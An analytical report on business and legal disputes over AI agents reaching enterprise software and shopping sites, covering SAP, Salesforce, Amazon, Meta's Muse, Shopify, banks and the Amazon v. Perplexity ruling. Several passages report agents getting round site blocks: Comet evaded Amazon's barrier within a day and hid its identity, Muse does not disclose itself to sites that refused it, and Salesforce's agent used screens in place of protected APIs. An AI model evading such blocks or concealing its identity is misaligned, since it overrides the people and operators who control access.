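On 9 June SAP released a security patch that Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) had presented as the start of enforcement. The patch blocks outside use of ODP-RFC, an internal SAP interface that companies had been using to copy data in bulk to other systems, whether or not an agent is making the request. Customers can suspend the patch until 31 December 2026 while they move to an alternative. They can also reach the same data through a related interface, ODP over OData, which SAP says it has no plans to restrict.

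SAP has applied the clause on agents more leniently than its wording suggests. In a presentation, SAP promises dialogue before restrictions, with no automatic blocks or penalties. It says integrations that use published APIs as documented should continue to work, and customers may keep code they wrote themselves if they don't use it to evade the policy. ODP-RFC was the only interface on the prohibited list, though SAP's lead software architect, Christof Momm, expected more to follow.

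One webinar participant pointed out that the policy is much stricter than SAP's FAQ. SAP replied that the policy sets the legal framework and the FAQ explains how to work within it. That isn't entirely reassuring, since the policy would presumably carry more weight in a dispute. Forrester advised customers to get SAP's commitments in writing. CustomerThink's *SAP Draws a Perimeter around Agentic AI* (2026) doubts that the policy's literal wording will last through two more revisions.

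### Stability or advantage?

SAP's main argument is about the load that agents put on its systems. An agent that knows little about a system often works by trial and error, so it makes many more calls. According to Momm, traffic to some SAP products grew so sharply that the company had to slow down some customers to protect others. SAP also cites security, including attacks through software used to build AI systems, such as one involving LiteLLM, a tool for connecting programs to language models.

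The policy also protects the design of SAP's software and data. Customers can read much of the code, but Momm said this doesn't mean they may use everything in it. The policy bans using APIs for competitive analysis, a restriction that has little to do with preventing server overload.

Within days, DSAG, the German-speaking SAP user group, called the restrictions unacceptable (Färbinger, 2026, *SAP API Disruption*). Many customers and partners had come to depend on undocumented interfaces that SAP had tolerated. Three weeks later, *SAP API Policy* (E3 Magazine, 2026) described the group's concern that the rules could make it harder for customers to plan and innovate.

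Forrester argues that SAP is restricting competitors because its own agents are behind, and that SAP could have charged for better products instead. It also says that agents from Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow can reach SAP data only through one of SAP's Joule agents. SAP's later guidance contradicts this by allowing any company's AI to connect through A2A or MCP, including through MCP servers that SAP doesn't run.

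A weaker form of the accusation, that SAP favors its own agents, still seems right. On SAP's preferred route, the outside agent passes on a request and SAP's agent does the work. SAP says its agents know the context and so make fewer wasteful calls. This is plausible, as Pan and Hou's agent-first tools also needed fewer calls, but other companies can build good tools too. Concern about load is a reason to limit the rate of every agent's calls, but it doesn't explain why SAP prefers its own agents.

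At a conference in the autumn, Salesforce demonstrated one way around SAP's policy, using an agent that entered suppliers in SAP on its own, according to Monitor's *Bitka za uporabniško izkušnjo se seli na področje umetne inteligence* (2026), a Slovenian report. Salesforce said that the agent had used SAP's ordinary user interface, through service accounts, and had not called the protected APIs. Experts disagreed about whether this broke the rules. Clause 2.2.2 covers API use, which favours Salesforce, but the ban on circumvention mentions impersonation and "similar mechanisms". If SAP loses that argument, its policy will lead some agents to click through screens instead of calling APIs, which is usually more expensive. Salesforce, meanwhile, was planning to register outside agents that access its own systems.

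### ServiceNow and Workday

ServiceNow, whose software runs IT help desks and other internal services, lets outside agents carry out work in its system through Action Fabric. It charges customers for each operation the agents perform instead of selling them seats for the agents.

When a vendor charges per operation, the price of a task depends on what counts as an operation. Resetting a password, updating the ticket and closing it could be three operations if each has its own tool, or one if a single tool does all three. To compare two vendors, a customer needs to know what each charges for a finished task, not just per operation.

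In 2025 Workday, which sells payroll and personnel software, announced a system for customers to register and manage other companies' agents alongside Workday's own. The register helps with security because a company can see which agents have access to its staff records and remove those it no longer wants. It would also give Workday the information it needs to charge for those agents.

### The break-even point

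Suppose an agent replaces *n* seats that each bring in a price *p* per month, and the vendor charges *c* per operation. The vendor loses *np* in seat fees and earns *cN* if the agent performs *N* operations. It breaks even when the two are equal:

*N* = *np* / *c*

Constellation Research's *Salesforce revamps Agentforce pricing with Flex Credits* gives a 2025 price for Salesforce's own agents of $500 for 100,000 credits. Each action uses 20 credits, so it costs $0.10. This example assumes that outside agents are charged the same rate and that a seat costs $150 a month. If an agent replaces ten seats, the vendor needs 10 × $150 / $0.10 = 15,000 actions a month to make up the lost revenue. That is 1,500 actions for each lost seat, or about 71 per working day in a month of 21 working days.

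To see whether an agent would do that much, suppose the ten employees handled support cases and the agent needs five operations per case.

| Cases per employee per day, before the agent | Agent's operations per month | Metered income | Change from $1,500 in seat fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,500 | $1,050 | −$450 |
| 14 | 14,700 | $1,470 | −$30 |
| 20 | 21,000 | $2,100 | +$600 |

The vendor does well from busy departments with simple, repetitive work, where an agent is also most likely to replace people. It loses money where each employee handled a few difficult cases. The result depends heavily on the price. At one cent per operation, the vendor would need 150,000 operations a month.

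The formula leaves out the vendor's cost of serving each call. If that were two cents, the vendor would keep eight cents per call and need 18,750 calls to recover $1,500. Free allowances also raise the number of calls needed. Salesforce gave customers on its larger plans 100,000 credits at no charge, enough for 5,000 actions.

More importantly, the formula applies only if the customer cancels the seats. If the ten employees stay and use the agent as an assistant, the vendor keeps its $1,500 and earns extra income from every metered operation. Customers could reasonably complain of paying twice for the same work, which may be why Salesforce's December pricing applies the charge to the more autonomous kind of agent.

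### Who pays, and how much

Under Salesforce's plan, the company that uses the agent pays the access charge. A business that connects Claude to Salesforce would pay both for the model and for what the model does in Salesforce. The access charge could easily exceed the cost of the model. In the tests by Bechard and colleagues, the cheapest route with Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $0.15 per task in model use. At ten cents per operation, a task with only two operations would add $0.20 in access charges. Switching to a cheaper model would reduce only the model cost.

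Seat fees are also much easier to budget for. A company with 200 licences knows what it will pay next month, whereas an agent may handle the same request with three calls one day and twelve the next. At ten cents a call, an agent stuck in a loop making one billable call per second would cost $360 an hour. A spending cap would prevent that, but could also stop a legitimate job halfway through, with half the records changed.

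Metering can also make customers pay for the vendor's bad design. At ten cents per call, the conventional API in Pan and Hou's test would have cost 48 cents per task, and their agent-first version 32 cents. A vendor that charges per call has less reason to improve its API unless customers compare the cost of whole tasks and threaten to leave. The contract should also specify whether the customer pays for both calls when an agent has to repeat one after a lost connection.

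When Salesforce launched Flex Credits, it cited a survey in which 90% of chief information officers said that managing AI costs limited the value they got from AI. Paying by the action lets a company start small, which was part of Salesforce's pitch, but it doesn't make the cost of a large deployment easier to predict. Salesforce's older price of $2 per conversation is more predictable, but it equals the price of 20 actions at ten cents each, so customers whose conversations take fewer actions pay extra for that predictability. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), who work for Salesforce, add in *The AI Bill You're Not Watching* that companies watch their token bills because those appear on an invoice, while agents also use up other company resources. Salesforce's new charge would put one more of these costs on an invoice.

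Forrester reported in May that Joule Studio, SAP's tool for building agents, was free until 31 December 2026, as was running the agents. SAP had not disclosed what it would charge for either in 2027, or for heavy use of its gateway. Forrester compared this with Microsoft's strategy for Teams, which was free to adopt and later hard to leave. The temporary exemption from the June patch also ends on 31 December, so some customers may have to replace an old data connection just as they find out what the new tools cost.

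### Paying to reach one's own data

Customers often object that the records are theirs. They entered the orders and phone numbers, and they already pay for the software that stores them. Forrester thinks SAP's new policy could revive the distrust from a 2017 controversy over "indirect access", when SAP sought licence fees for other companies' software that used data in SAP systems.

Vendors can defend charging for agent access by arguing that an agent uses more than the data. When it submits a discount for approval, the platform checks the agent's permissions, applies the customer's rules and notifies the right manager. These steps cost money to run and provide much of the software's value. The argument is much weaker when an agent only looks up a phone number. Yet Salesforce's published price for its own agents is 20 credits whether they answer a question or update a record. Fairer pricing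 might make simple reads free up to a generous limit and charge for operations that start a workflow.

A customer that dislikes the terms can try to leave. SAP states in its policy that it doesn't limit any legal duty to let customers export their data or switch provider, and the European Union's Data Act imposes such duties on cloud services. But exported data starts going out of date immediately, so an agent could use it to analyse last year's sales but would need the live system to pay a supplier or change an order. A customer that switches would also have to rebuild its permissions and approval rules elsewhere. The policy doesn't specify how much copying counts as "large-scale", so a company that wants to keep a second, regularly updated copy can't tell from the text alone when it needs an approved route.

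Open protocols remove only part of this difficulty. MCP makes it easier to replace one agent with another, but it doesn't move the records or the rules to a different vendor. According to LeMagIT's *Dreamforce 2026* (2026), Salesforce's ready-made "intelligent interfaces" look simpler to deploy but bring a form of lock-in, even as the company opens the systems underneath. In an interview reported by Tredger (2026) in *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule*, SAP's technology chief, Philipp Herzig, said customers can still switch AI models if they keep their uses fairly generic, but conceded that tailoring inevitably brings some lock-in.

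## Amazon and Shopify: refusing or admitting Meta's shopping agent

Salesforce and SAP can charge the companies whose agents use their software. An online retailer, however, usually lets anyone browse for free and earns its money from sales or from advertisements beside the goods, so its decision about outside agents depends heavily on which of the two it relies on. In September 2026, Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, had just launched Muse, an agent that can shop for its users. Within about a day of each other, Amazon blocked Muse and Shopify, whose software runs other companies' online stores, agreed to let it pay at those stores' checkouts. Retailers use the term "agentic commerce" for buying and selling in which an agent searches, chooses or pays for its principal.

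### The events of September

Muse runs on a virtual machine, a sealed-off computer in Meta's cloud, where it visits websites with its own browser. Someone who wants a kettle for under $40 can send it a message and close the app. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the agent can log in to sites with passwords the user supplies, and it asks for approval before it buys. It can pay with a single-use card number generated by Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe.

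Amazon had asked Meta to leave its site out of Muse entirely. Meta refused, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026). Bishop (2026) reported the block on 20 September in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon got a message that access by an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use", according to *Agentic AI* (Mousicos, 2026).

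Shopify announced the next day that Muse would be able to use Shop Pay, its checkout service, across the stores on its platform. Albu (2026), in *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI*, contrasts this with Amazon's refusal. Meta had already listed Shop Pay as "coming soon" when it launched Muse, although the timing made Shopify's announcement look like a reply to Amazon. Holloway (2026), in *Shopify shares jump 8% as Meta's Muse AI agent adds Shop Pay*, reports that Shopify's shares rose 8% although the companies hadn't disclosed the terms. Kitson (2026), in *Meta's Muse will soon be able to complete purchases for users*, notes that the feature had yet to launch on 1 October.

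Most of Shopify's merchants probably made no decision about Muse. According to *Shopify Now Enrolls Your Store In Every New AI Shopping Channel* (Manic, 2026), a default setting shared eligible stores' products with Meta on launch day.

Amazon sued the start-up Perplexity over a shopping agent in November 2025, and in October 2026 it stopped Elon Musk's Grok Bot from placing orders, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026). It was still blocking outside agents on 3 December, according to International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026).

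### Did Muse take customers' passwords?

According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon complained that Muse captured customers' login details and shopped without disclosing that it was an agent or that it belonged to Meta. Amazon called this a risk to security and privacy, and told Forbes that outside apps should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate".

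Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment details. The two accounts could both be true, although TechSpot thinks they partly contradict each other. The customer's password goes into secure storage on Meta's machine, where Muse can use it without the model reading it, so a malicious web page can't trick the model into repeating it. But Meta still holds the password. The company promises a later version encrypted with a key that only the user has, so that "not even Meta" can get at the data, which implies that Meta could get at it at launch.

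Hiding the password also doesn't limit what Muse can do once it has logged in. To limit that, Meta has a second agent, Sentinel, which must approve everything Muse sends to the internet, and it asks the user before each purchase. These precautions are sensible, but Amazon, like the shop in the refund example, can't verify them.

Meta's launch announcement doesn't address the complaint about disclosure. Muse could identify itself to every site it visits, but Amazon could then easily tell it from a person and block it. Meta therefore has little to gain from identifying Muse to a site that has already refused it.

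### What a customer's attention is worth

Amazon sells placements to brands that want shoppers to see their products first. According to TechSpot, Amazon made $68 billion from advertising last year, about 10% of its total revenue. Amazon's annual reports count video and display advertising as advertising revenue, so not all of it depends on people looking at search results. Advertising probably accounts for much more than 10% of profit, because showing an advertisement costs far less than buying and shipping a product, but Amazon doesn't publish that figure.

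Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, puts Amazon among the retailers that want to keep control of human attention, which they can sell to advertisers and use to suggest extra purchases. Muse goes straight to the pages where that happens. Mousicos cites data from HUMAN, a security company, in which 84% of Muse's requests were for product and search pages. Brands generally pay for sponsored listings by the click, so an undisclosed agent that clicked on one could cost the brand money without any person having seen it. (Whether sponsored listings sway agents is a separate question, which experiments have tested.)

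Shopify has much less to lose, because it collects its payment fee whether the buyer browses a store or sends an agent. Its annual report for 2024 recorded revenue of $8.9 billion, of which $2.4 billion came from subscriptions and $6.5 billion from "merchant solutions", mostly fees for processing payments. Merchants sold about $292 billion of goods through the platform that year, so merchant solutions brought in roughly $2.20 per $100 of sales.

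### When admitting an agent pays

A simple model shows how much this difference matters. Suppose that a share *x* of agents' orders are extra, meaning that the business would not have received them if it had kept agents out. Each extra order earns a margin *m*. The remaining orders would have come from people anyway, and on each of these the business loses advertising income *a* and the profit on add-on sales *u*. Every agent order also brings an extra cost *f* from fraud and returns. Admitting agents pays if:

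*xm* > (1 − *x*)(*a* + *u*) + *f*

The business breaks even when *x* = (*a* + *u* + *f*) / (*m* + *a* + *u*).

The amounts below are invented, except for the platform's margin, which is based on Shopify's $2.20 and assumes $1 is left after processing costs. The platform's other losses are small because it earns only a fee on add-on sales and its merchants bear most of the cost of returns.

| Per $100 order | Marketplace that sells advertising | Platform that takes a transaction fee |
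|---|---|---|
| Margin on an extra order (*m*) | $8.00 | $1.00 |
| Lost advertising (*a*) | $5.00 | $0.00 |
| Lost profit on add-ons (*u*) | $2.00 | $0.05 |
| Extra fraud and returns (*f*) | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| Result of 1,000 agent orders, 300 of them extra | −$3,500 | +$165 |
| Extra orders needed to break even | 53% | 14% |

With the same customers and the same agent, the marketplace loses money while the platform makes money. To avoid a loss, the marketplace would need more than half of the agent's orders to be new business.

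Amazon is unlikely to be near that share at present. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that 59.7% of consumers' most recent AI-assisted purchases ended on Amazon's own website. If shoppers ask a chatbot for advice and then come to Amazon anyway, Amazon gains little by letting the chatbot complete the purchase. A small, little-known store has more to gain, since an agent may bring it customers who would never have found it otherwise. Amazon's calculation would change if people started letting their agents choose the shop. A blocked agent would then buy elsewhere, so orders that Amazon now receives without admitting agents would count as extra.

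The model treats Shopify and its merchants as one business, although they are separate. If an agent orders the wrong size, the merchant pays for the return, while Shopify at most refunds a fee. The merchant also loses the chance to show the customer its other products. A default setting that suits Shopify may therefore not suit every store it covers.

### How much agents buy

Many people use AI for shopping, but fewer trust it to make purchases. Wahba (2026) reports in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, while only 23% trust it to handle transactions. An American Express survey found that 55% of US consumers had used an agent for at least one step of a purchase, according to Bacudo (2026) in *American Express unveils playbook for AI-led shopping*. That step could be as small as comparing two prices. PYMNTS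 estimates that about 61 million Americans start their shopping research with AI.

Completed purchases are much rarer. In November 2026, Bain estimated that agents made 0.4% of the world's e-commerce transactions and 0.2% of their value, so an agent's average purchase is worth about half the online average. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was more positive in October, saying that about a quarter of Muse's 10 million users shopped through it and spent an average of $200 per order. If each of those 2.5 million people had placed one order, they would have spent $500 million in total. Because $200 is a lot for an online order, either Muse's users buy unusually expensive things or Bain and Zuckerberg were counting different activities.

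*Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Cheq, a company that verifies shopping agents, recorded a hundredfold increase in agent traffic. But an agent may load dozens of pages without buying anything, and if agent traffic started very low, agents could still account for a small share of sales. Cheq also benefits if retailers worry about agents.

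Agents still make many mistakes when they buy. In November, Visa published a test of 22 models on tasks such as buying a TV or a laptop. Slashdot reports that the models failed about 43% of the runs, and that in more than half of the failures the agent bought something that didn't meet the customer's requirements. More than a fifth of all runs therefore ended in a wrong purchase. If customers returned a fifth of the marketplace's agent orders at a cost of $10 each, *f* would rise to $2 and the break-even share to 60%. Muse's request for approval should let users catch some of these errors if they read it.

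### Partial admission

Most retailers have settled somewhere between Amazon and Shopify. PYMNTS, International Business Times and the CNBC report describe these policies in the autumn of 2026:

| Retailer | What outside agents may do |
|---|---|
| QVC | Complete purchases |
| Walmart | Shop if Walmart has approved them, within limits the customer sets |
| Tapestry, owner of Coach | Browse, but not use the company's own checkout; Tapestry also sells through Google's AI tools |
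| Gap | Browse, but not check out |
| Amazon | Nothing |

Under Walmart's arrangement with Google, Walmart's own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket when a shopper picks a Walmart product in Gemini, Google's assistant. Gemini brings in the customer, but Walmart can still suggest other products, such as batteries for a torch. In the model's terms, Walmart is trying to gain the extra orders without giving up *u*, and perhaps without giving up all of *a*. Walmart has also welcomed Muse and advertised that partnership for Black Friday.

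Letting agents browse but not buy protects the checkout, where most of the fraud risk lies, and means the customer still finishes the order on the retailer's own pages. It does little for a retailer that depends on advertising, because its advertisers don't want to pay for ads shown to an agent reading the search results.

An August audit by Billions Network, an agent security company, found that Target and others sometimes blocked shopping agents by accident rather than as a matter of policy. When an agent fails at a checkout, its user can't easily tell whether the shop refused it, mistook it for an attack or had a page the agent couldn't use.

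### Banks and card issuers

Banks, which don't sell sponsored product listings, have also been turning agents away. On 27 November, American Express told customers that agents using their credentials to sign in to their accounts might no longer be able to connect. A month earlier, Bank of America had asked customers not to give agents their passwords and warned that they could be responsible for the consequences, subject to consumer protection rules, according to Keverenge's *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords* (2026). PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) and *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) describe similar changes at those two banks.

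Banks are more divided over letting agents pay with cards than over letting them log in to accounts. JPMorgan Chase blocks purchases by agents using card numbers that customers have given them, while agents are already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). Stripe's one-time cards avoid the problem, but merchants say that these count as commercial cards and cost more to accept, which reduces *m* slightly further.

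American Express has paired its refusal with an approved route for agents. Its *The next generation of commerce* describes a system in which cardholders link their cards to verified agents, which pay with substitute credentials instead of the card number. The company also offers purchase protection for registered agents. *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* (Apetrei, 2026) reports that the wallet, the first service to use the system, lets an agent prepare an order but requires the cardholder to confirm it. American Express has a commercial reason to reassure cardholders. Its head of innovation, Luke Gebb, told Fortune (2026) that confident customers would bring more transactions to its network.

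### Security or advertising?

The banks' behaviour suggests that Amazon's worry about passwords is more than an excuse. American Express, like Shopify, profits when agents buy things, but it still doesn't want them logging in as its customers. In September, a coalition of global banks warned that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*). Banks have their own interest in avoiding liability, but that is because stolen credentials cost them money.

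Security doesn't explain why Amazon's block is so broad, however. Amazon keeps Muse from browsing as well as buying, although browsing requires no password. Gap and Coach allow browsing but not buying. Amazon also hasn't offered Muse a safer form of access, such as a token that would let an agent fill a basket but leave payment to the customer, which existing technology has long made possible. And if Amazon were concerned only about disclosure, it could have asked Meta to make Muse identify itself, but it asked Meta to remove Amazon's site altogether.

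Amazon could answer that it has no duty to provide access for a competitor, particularly while it is developing its own shopping agents. That position is reasonable, but it is a commercial one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has been fairly open about this, saying that the company expects to work with outside agents over time if the "value exchange" is right. In the marketplace example, the agent's developer would have to pay at least $3.50 per order to cover the loss when 30% of the orders are extra.

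## Amazon v. Perplexity: who accesses a website when an agent does the clicking

In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, which makes AI search tools, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law in the United States. Customers had let Perplexity's shopping agent into their accounts, but Amazon had told it to stay out. The appeals court did not decide whose permission counts, because it found that the customer, not Perplexity, was probably the one entering Amazon's computers.

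### How Comet shops

Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer, as Chrome does. It has an optional agent, which the court called the Assistant. If a customer asks the Assistant to find a phone charger on Amazon, it takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The Assistant follows them in the browser, and the browser contacts Amazon. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's analysis, stresses that Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's directly.

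Amazon wanted the agent to identify itself. Browsers normally send websites a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software making the request. Perplexity declined to use a string that would reveal the Assistant and so allow Amazon to block it. In its complaint, as quoted by Educated Guesswork, Amazon says that its Conditions of Use require agents to identify themselves and that it needs this information to protect customers.

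Amazon also argued that the Assistant put account data at risk and strained its advertising systems, which must identify automated traffic before billing advertisers. Perplexity replied that users' passwords stay on their own computers and that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads", according to Insurance Journal (2025). But the screenshots go to Perplexity, so storing the password locally doesn't keep the account private.

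### From injunction to amended complaint

Amazon tried to block the Assistant before suing. According to the complaint, reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September. On 31 October, Amazon's lawyer demanded that Perplexity stop (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*), and Amazon sued four days later.

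On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains one side while a case continues. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). On 4 August, a three-judge panel vacated the injunction. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the Ninth Circuit left the panel's ruling in place on 10 September.

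The case then went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, apparently the latest step in the case. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a great deal because the panel limited its ruling to the evidence it had seen.

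### Amazon's argument, premise by premise

SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) sets out what a company must prove to win this kind of claim. Amazon's argument can be stated as four premises.

| What Amazon must show | Basis for the claim | Ninth Circuit's view |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's computers | The Assistant enters customers' accounts, with instructions from Perplexity | Amazon is unlikely to prove this, because the user accesses them |
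| Perplexity lacked authorisation or exceeded it | Amazon had refused permission and put up a barrier | Not decided |
| Perplexity obtained information from a protected computer | The Assistant sends data from the customer's session to Perplexity | Not decided |
| The losses came to at least $5,000 within a year | Amazon's staff spent time building tools to block and detect Comet | Not decided |

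The term "protected computer" covers any computer used in interstate commerce, which clearly includes Amazon's servers. Amazon also easily met the loss requirement. According to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, Judge Chesney found "essentially undisputed evidence" that Amazon had spent well over $5,000. She concluded that the Assistant had the customers' permission but not Amazon's, and that Amazon would probably win.

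The Ninth Circuit rejected the access premise. It began with the wording of the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges read "whoever" to mean a person and called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Lawyers have quoted this line widely, but it doesn't clear Perplexity by itself, because the legal definition of "whoever" includes companies, and a company can use a tool to access a computer without authorisation.

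The court therefore had to decide who had used the tool to access Amazon's system. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court had defined access as entering a computer system or part of one. The user's browser entered Amazon's system, while Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions. The judges held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not, by themselves, amount to entry.

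The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA allows private lawsuits but also carries criminal penalties. If Perplexity committed a crime by helping someone buy a charger, the customer who asked for help might be an accomplice, and the judges thought Congress was unlikely to have intended this.

Perplexity's comparison of the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout makes the Assistant sound more passive than it is. Safari completes a form that the customer has opened, whereas Perplexity's servers help decide which charger's page to open. The court's distinction between guiding an entry and making one is reasonable for a law about break-ins, but it doesn't clear Perplexity of responsibility for what the Assistant does. The judges explicitly left that question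 open, including for tort claims (civil claims for wrongful harm).

The ruling is less convincing on Amazon's second claim, under California's computer crime law. That law also covers *causing* a computer to be accessed, and it defines access to include "causing input to" a computer. Instructions from Perplexity's servers arguably cause input to reach Amazon, but the panel held that the user was the one who accessed the site or caused the access. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision overall but notes that the California law is broader.

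### Facebook's two cases

Judge Chesney had relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power, a rival social network, used Facebook members' accounts with their permission to send messages through Facebook, and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held that Power needed permission from both the members and Facebook. If that rule applied to Comet, Amazon's refusal would make the access unauthorised.

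The panel in Amazon's case did not overrule *Power Ventures*. It pointed out that the earlier court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had focused mostly on authorisation. The two-permission requirement therefore applies only once a site has shown that the agent's developer accessed its computers.

*Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 decision by a federal district court in California, was closer to Perplexity's position. BrandTotal made a browser extension that collected data Meta had already sent to users' computers. The court found that this passive collection did not access Meta's servers. The Assistant is more active, since its clicks send new requests to Amazon. However, the panel saw an important similarity, which was that neither BrandTotal's nor Perplexity's own servers contacted the site.

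### Free speech, competition and control

Two groups of outside organisations supported Perplexity on appeal. EFF, a digital-rights group, joined by Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, argued that Comet's users, not Perplexity, access Amazon. The judges adopted this view and wrote that EFF's explanation "articulates the nature of the system most clearly".

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute were more concerned about the effects on other people who use automated tools. The institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* warns that Amazon's interpretation would discourage journalism and research in the public interest. If a platform could bring a hacking claim because it objected to a program, it could bring one against a reporter investigating the platform. The August ruling gives such reporters only limited protection. It helps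 toolmakers more than users because it treats the user as the one accessing the site.

Amazon's best argument is that it should know who is using its private servers and be able to refuse them. Its spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. This is a sensible rule for business partners, but the comparison doesn't show that breaking it is hacking. Few people would call it hacking if a delivery app listed a restaurant without permission.

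Amazon also had little evidence that it needed an injunction urgently. The judges considered its complaint about a worse shopping experience abstract, since customers who chose the Assistant would blame the Assistant for bad results. They found Amazon's evidence of security risks limited too. They said an injunction would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology. But these findings don't settle whether agents are safe to let in, and Amazon may be able to produce better evidence as the case continues.

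### Three variations on Comet

The result might change if the agent's browser ran on its developer's servers, as it does with Muse and ChatGPT's agent. Requests would then reach Amazon from the developer's machines, so the main fact in Perplexity's favour would be missing. The panel expressly declined to decide whether, on different facts, a developer's control over an agent could amount to entry. A site that had clearly refused the agent would have a much stronger claim, because it could argue that the developer accessed its computers and rely on *Power Ventures*.

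Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, thinks authorization shouldn't depend on where the browser runs, because the same purchase for the same customer shouldn't become a federal crime when the software runs on a different machine. Wu would instead ask whom the agent is acting for. A developer whose agent is doing what the customer asked would normally share the customer's permission, but would lose it by using the session for its own projects.

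There is some precedent for this. In *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018), a support company used automated tools to download Oracle's materials for Oracle's customers. The Ninth Circuit held that using a download method prohibited by Oracle's terms did not violate the California law when the customers were generally allowed to take the materials. In comments on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, mentions the *Cablevision* copyright case, which concerned a video recorder offered as a remote service. The court held that users made the recordings because they pressed the button.

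Wu's rule would treat similar purchases alike, but a site can't see what the customer asked the agent to do. Wu answers that the site can examine the requests it receives and get other evidence through a lawsuit, but a lawsuit is a slow way to find out whether a visitor is allowed on the site. Unless courts adopt Wu's rule, developers face less legal risk if they run the browser on the customer's computer.

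An agent that acts without being asked poses a different problem. The judges noted that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies on direction from the user, in a passage quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). A standing instruction to reorder coffee each month would probably count as direction. But if a future version of Comet detected an empty coffee jar in a photo and placed an order on its own, the customer would not have intended the visit, and under the ruling the agent isn't a person who could intend it.

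A court might then attribute the visit to the developer, especially if the developer had designed the agent to make such purchases. Or it might find that nobody had *intentionally* accessed the site, and Amazon would have to bring a different claim. The answer would be easier if the agent visited Amazon to collect prices for Perplexity's own database. Under Wu's test, the visit would then be Perplexity's, even if the agent ran on the customer's computer.

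An agent might also call an API with a user's access token. If the developer's servers make the call, the developer is probably the one accessing the service. If a program on the user's computer makes the call, the reasoning about Comet could apply. Either way, authorisation should be easier to establish than it was for Power, because the agent has permission from both the user, who agreed to the access, and the service, which issued the token. The service can withdraw its permission by cancelling the token, and *Power Ventures* would support the service if the developer then gained access by other means.

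*Van Buren* suggests how a token's scopes might matter. A police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to search. His department banned searches for that purpose, but the Supreme Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because the relevant part of the system was open to him. An agent that used an order-history token to reach payment details would be entering a part that was closed. SAP's ban on agents is different, because it can apply even when an agent's token is valid for the API it calls. Breaking that ban looks more like a breach of contract than hacking, although the Supreme Court left open whether contractual limits can also make access unauthorised.

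### What site owners can still do

The panel said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service "for its users". Those terms allow Amazon to close the accounts of customers who use prohibited agents, but Wu notes that nothing in the record suggests it has done so to anyone using the Assistant. Closing accounts is an unattractive option for Amazon because it punishes customers over a dispute with Perplexity. To win a contract claim against Perplexity itself, Amazon would normally have to show that Perplexity had agreed to the terms. Amazon could instead accuse Perplexity of inducing customers to break them, but that is a separate claim with its own requirements.

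A website can still win on contract claims when a claim under the CFAA, the federal hacking law, fails. The data company hiQ copied public profiles from LinkedIn, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that scraping public data was not unauthorised access under the CFAA. The district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and using fake profiles. According to Ropes & Gray, the case ended with hiQ owing $500,000 and permanently barred from that conduct.

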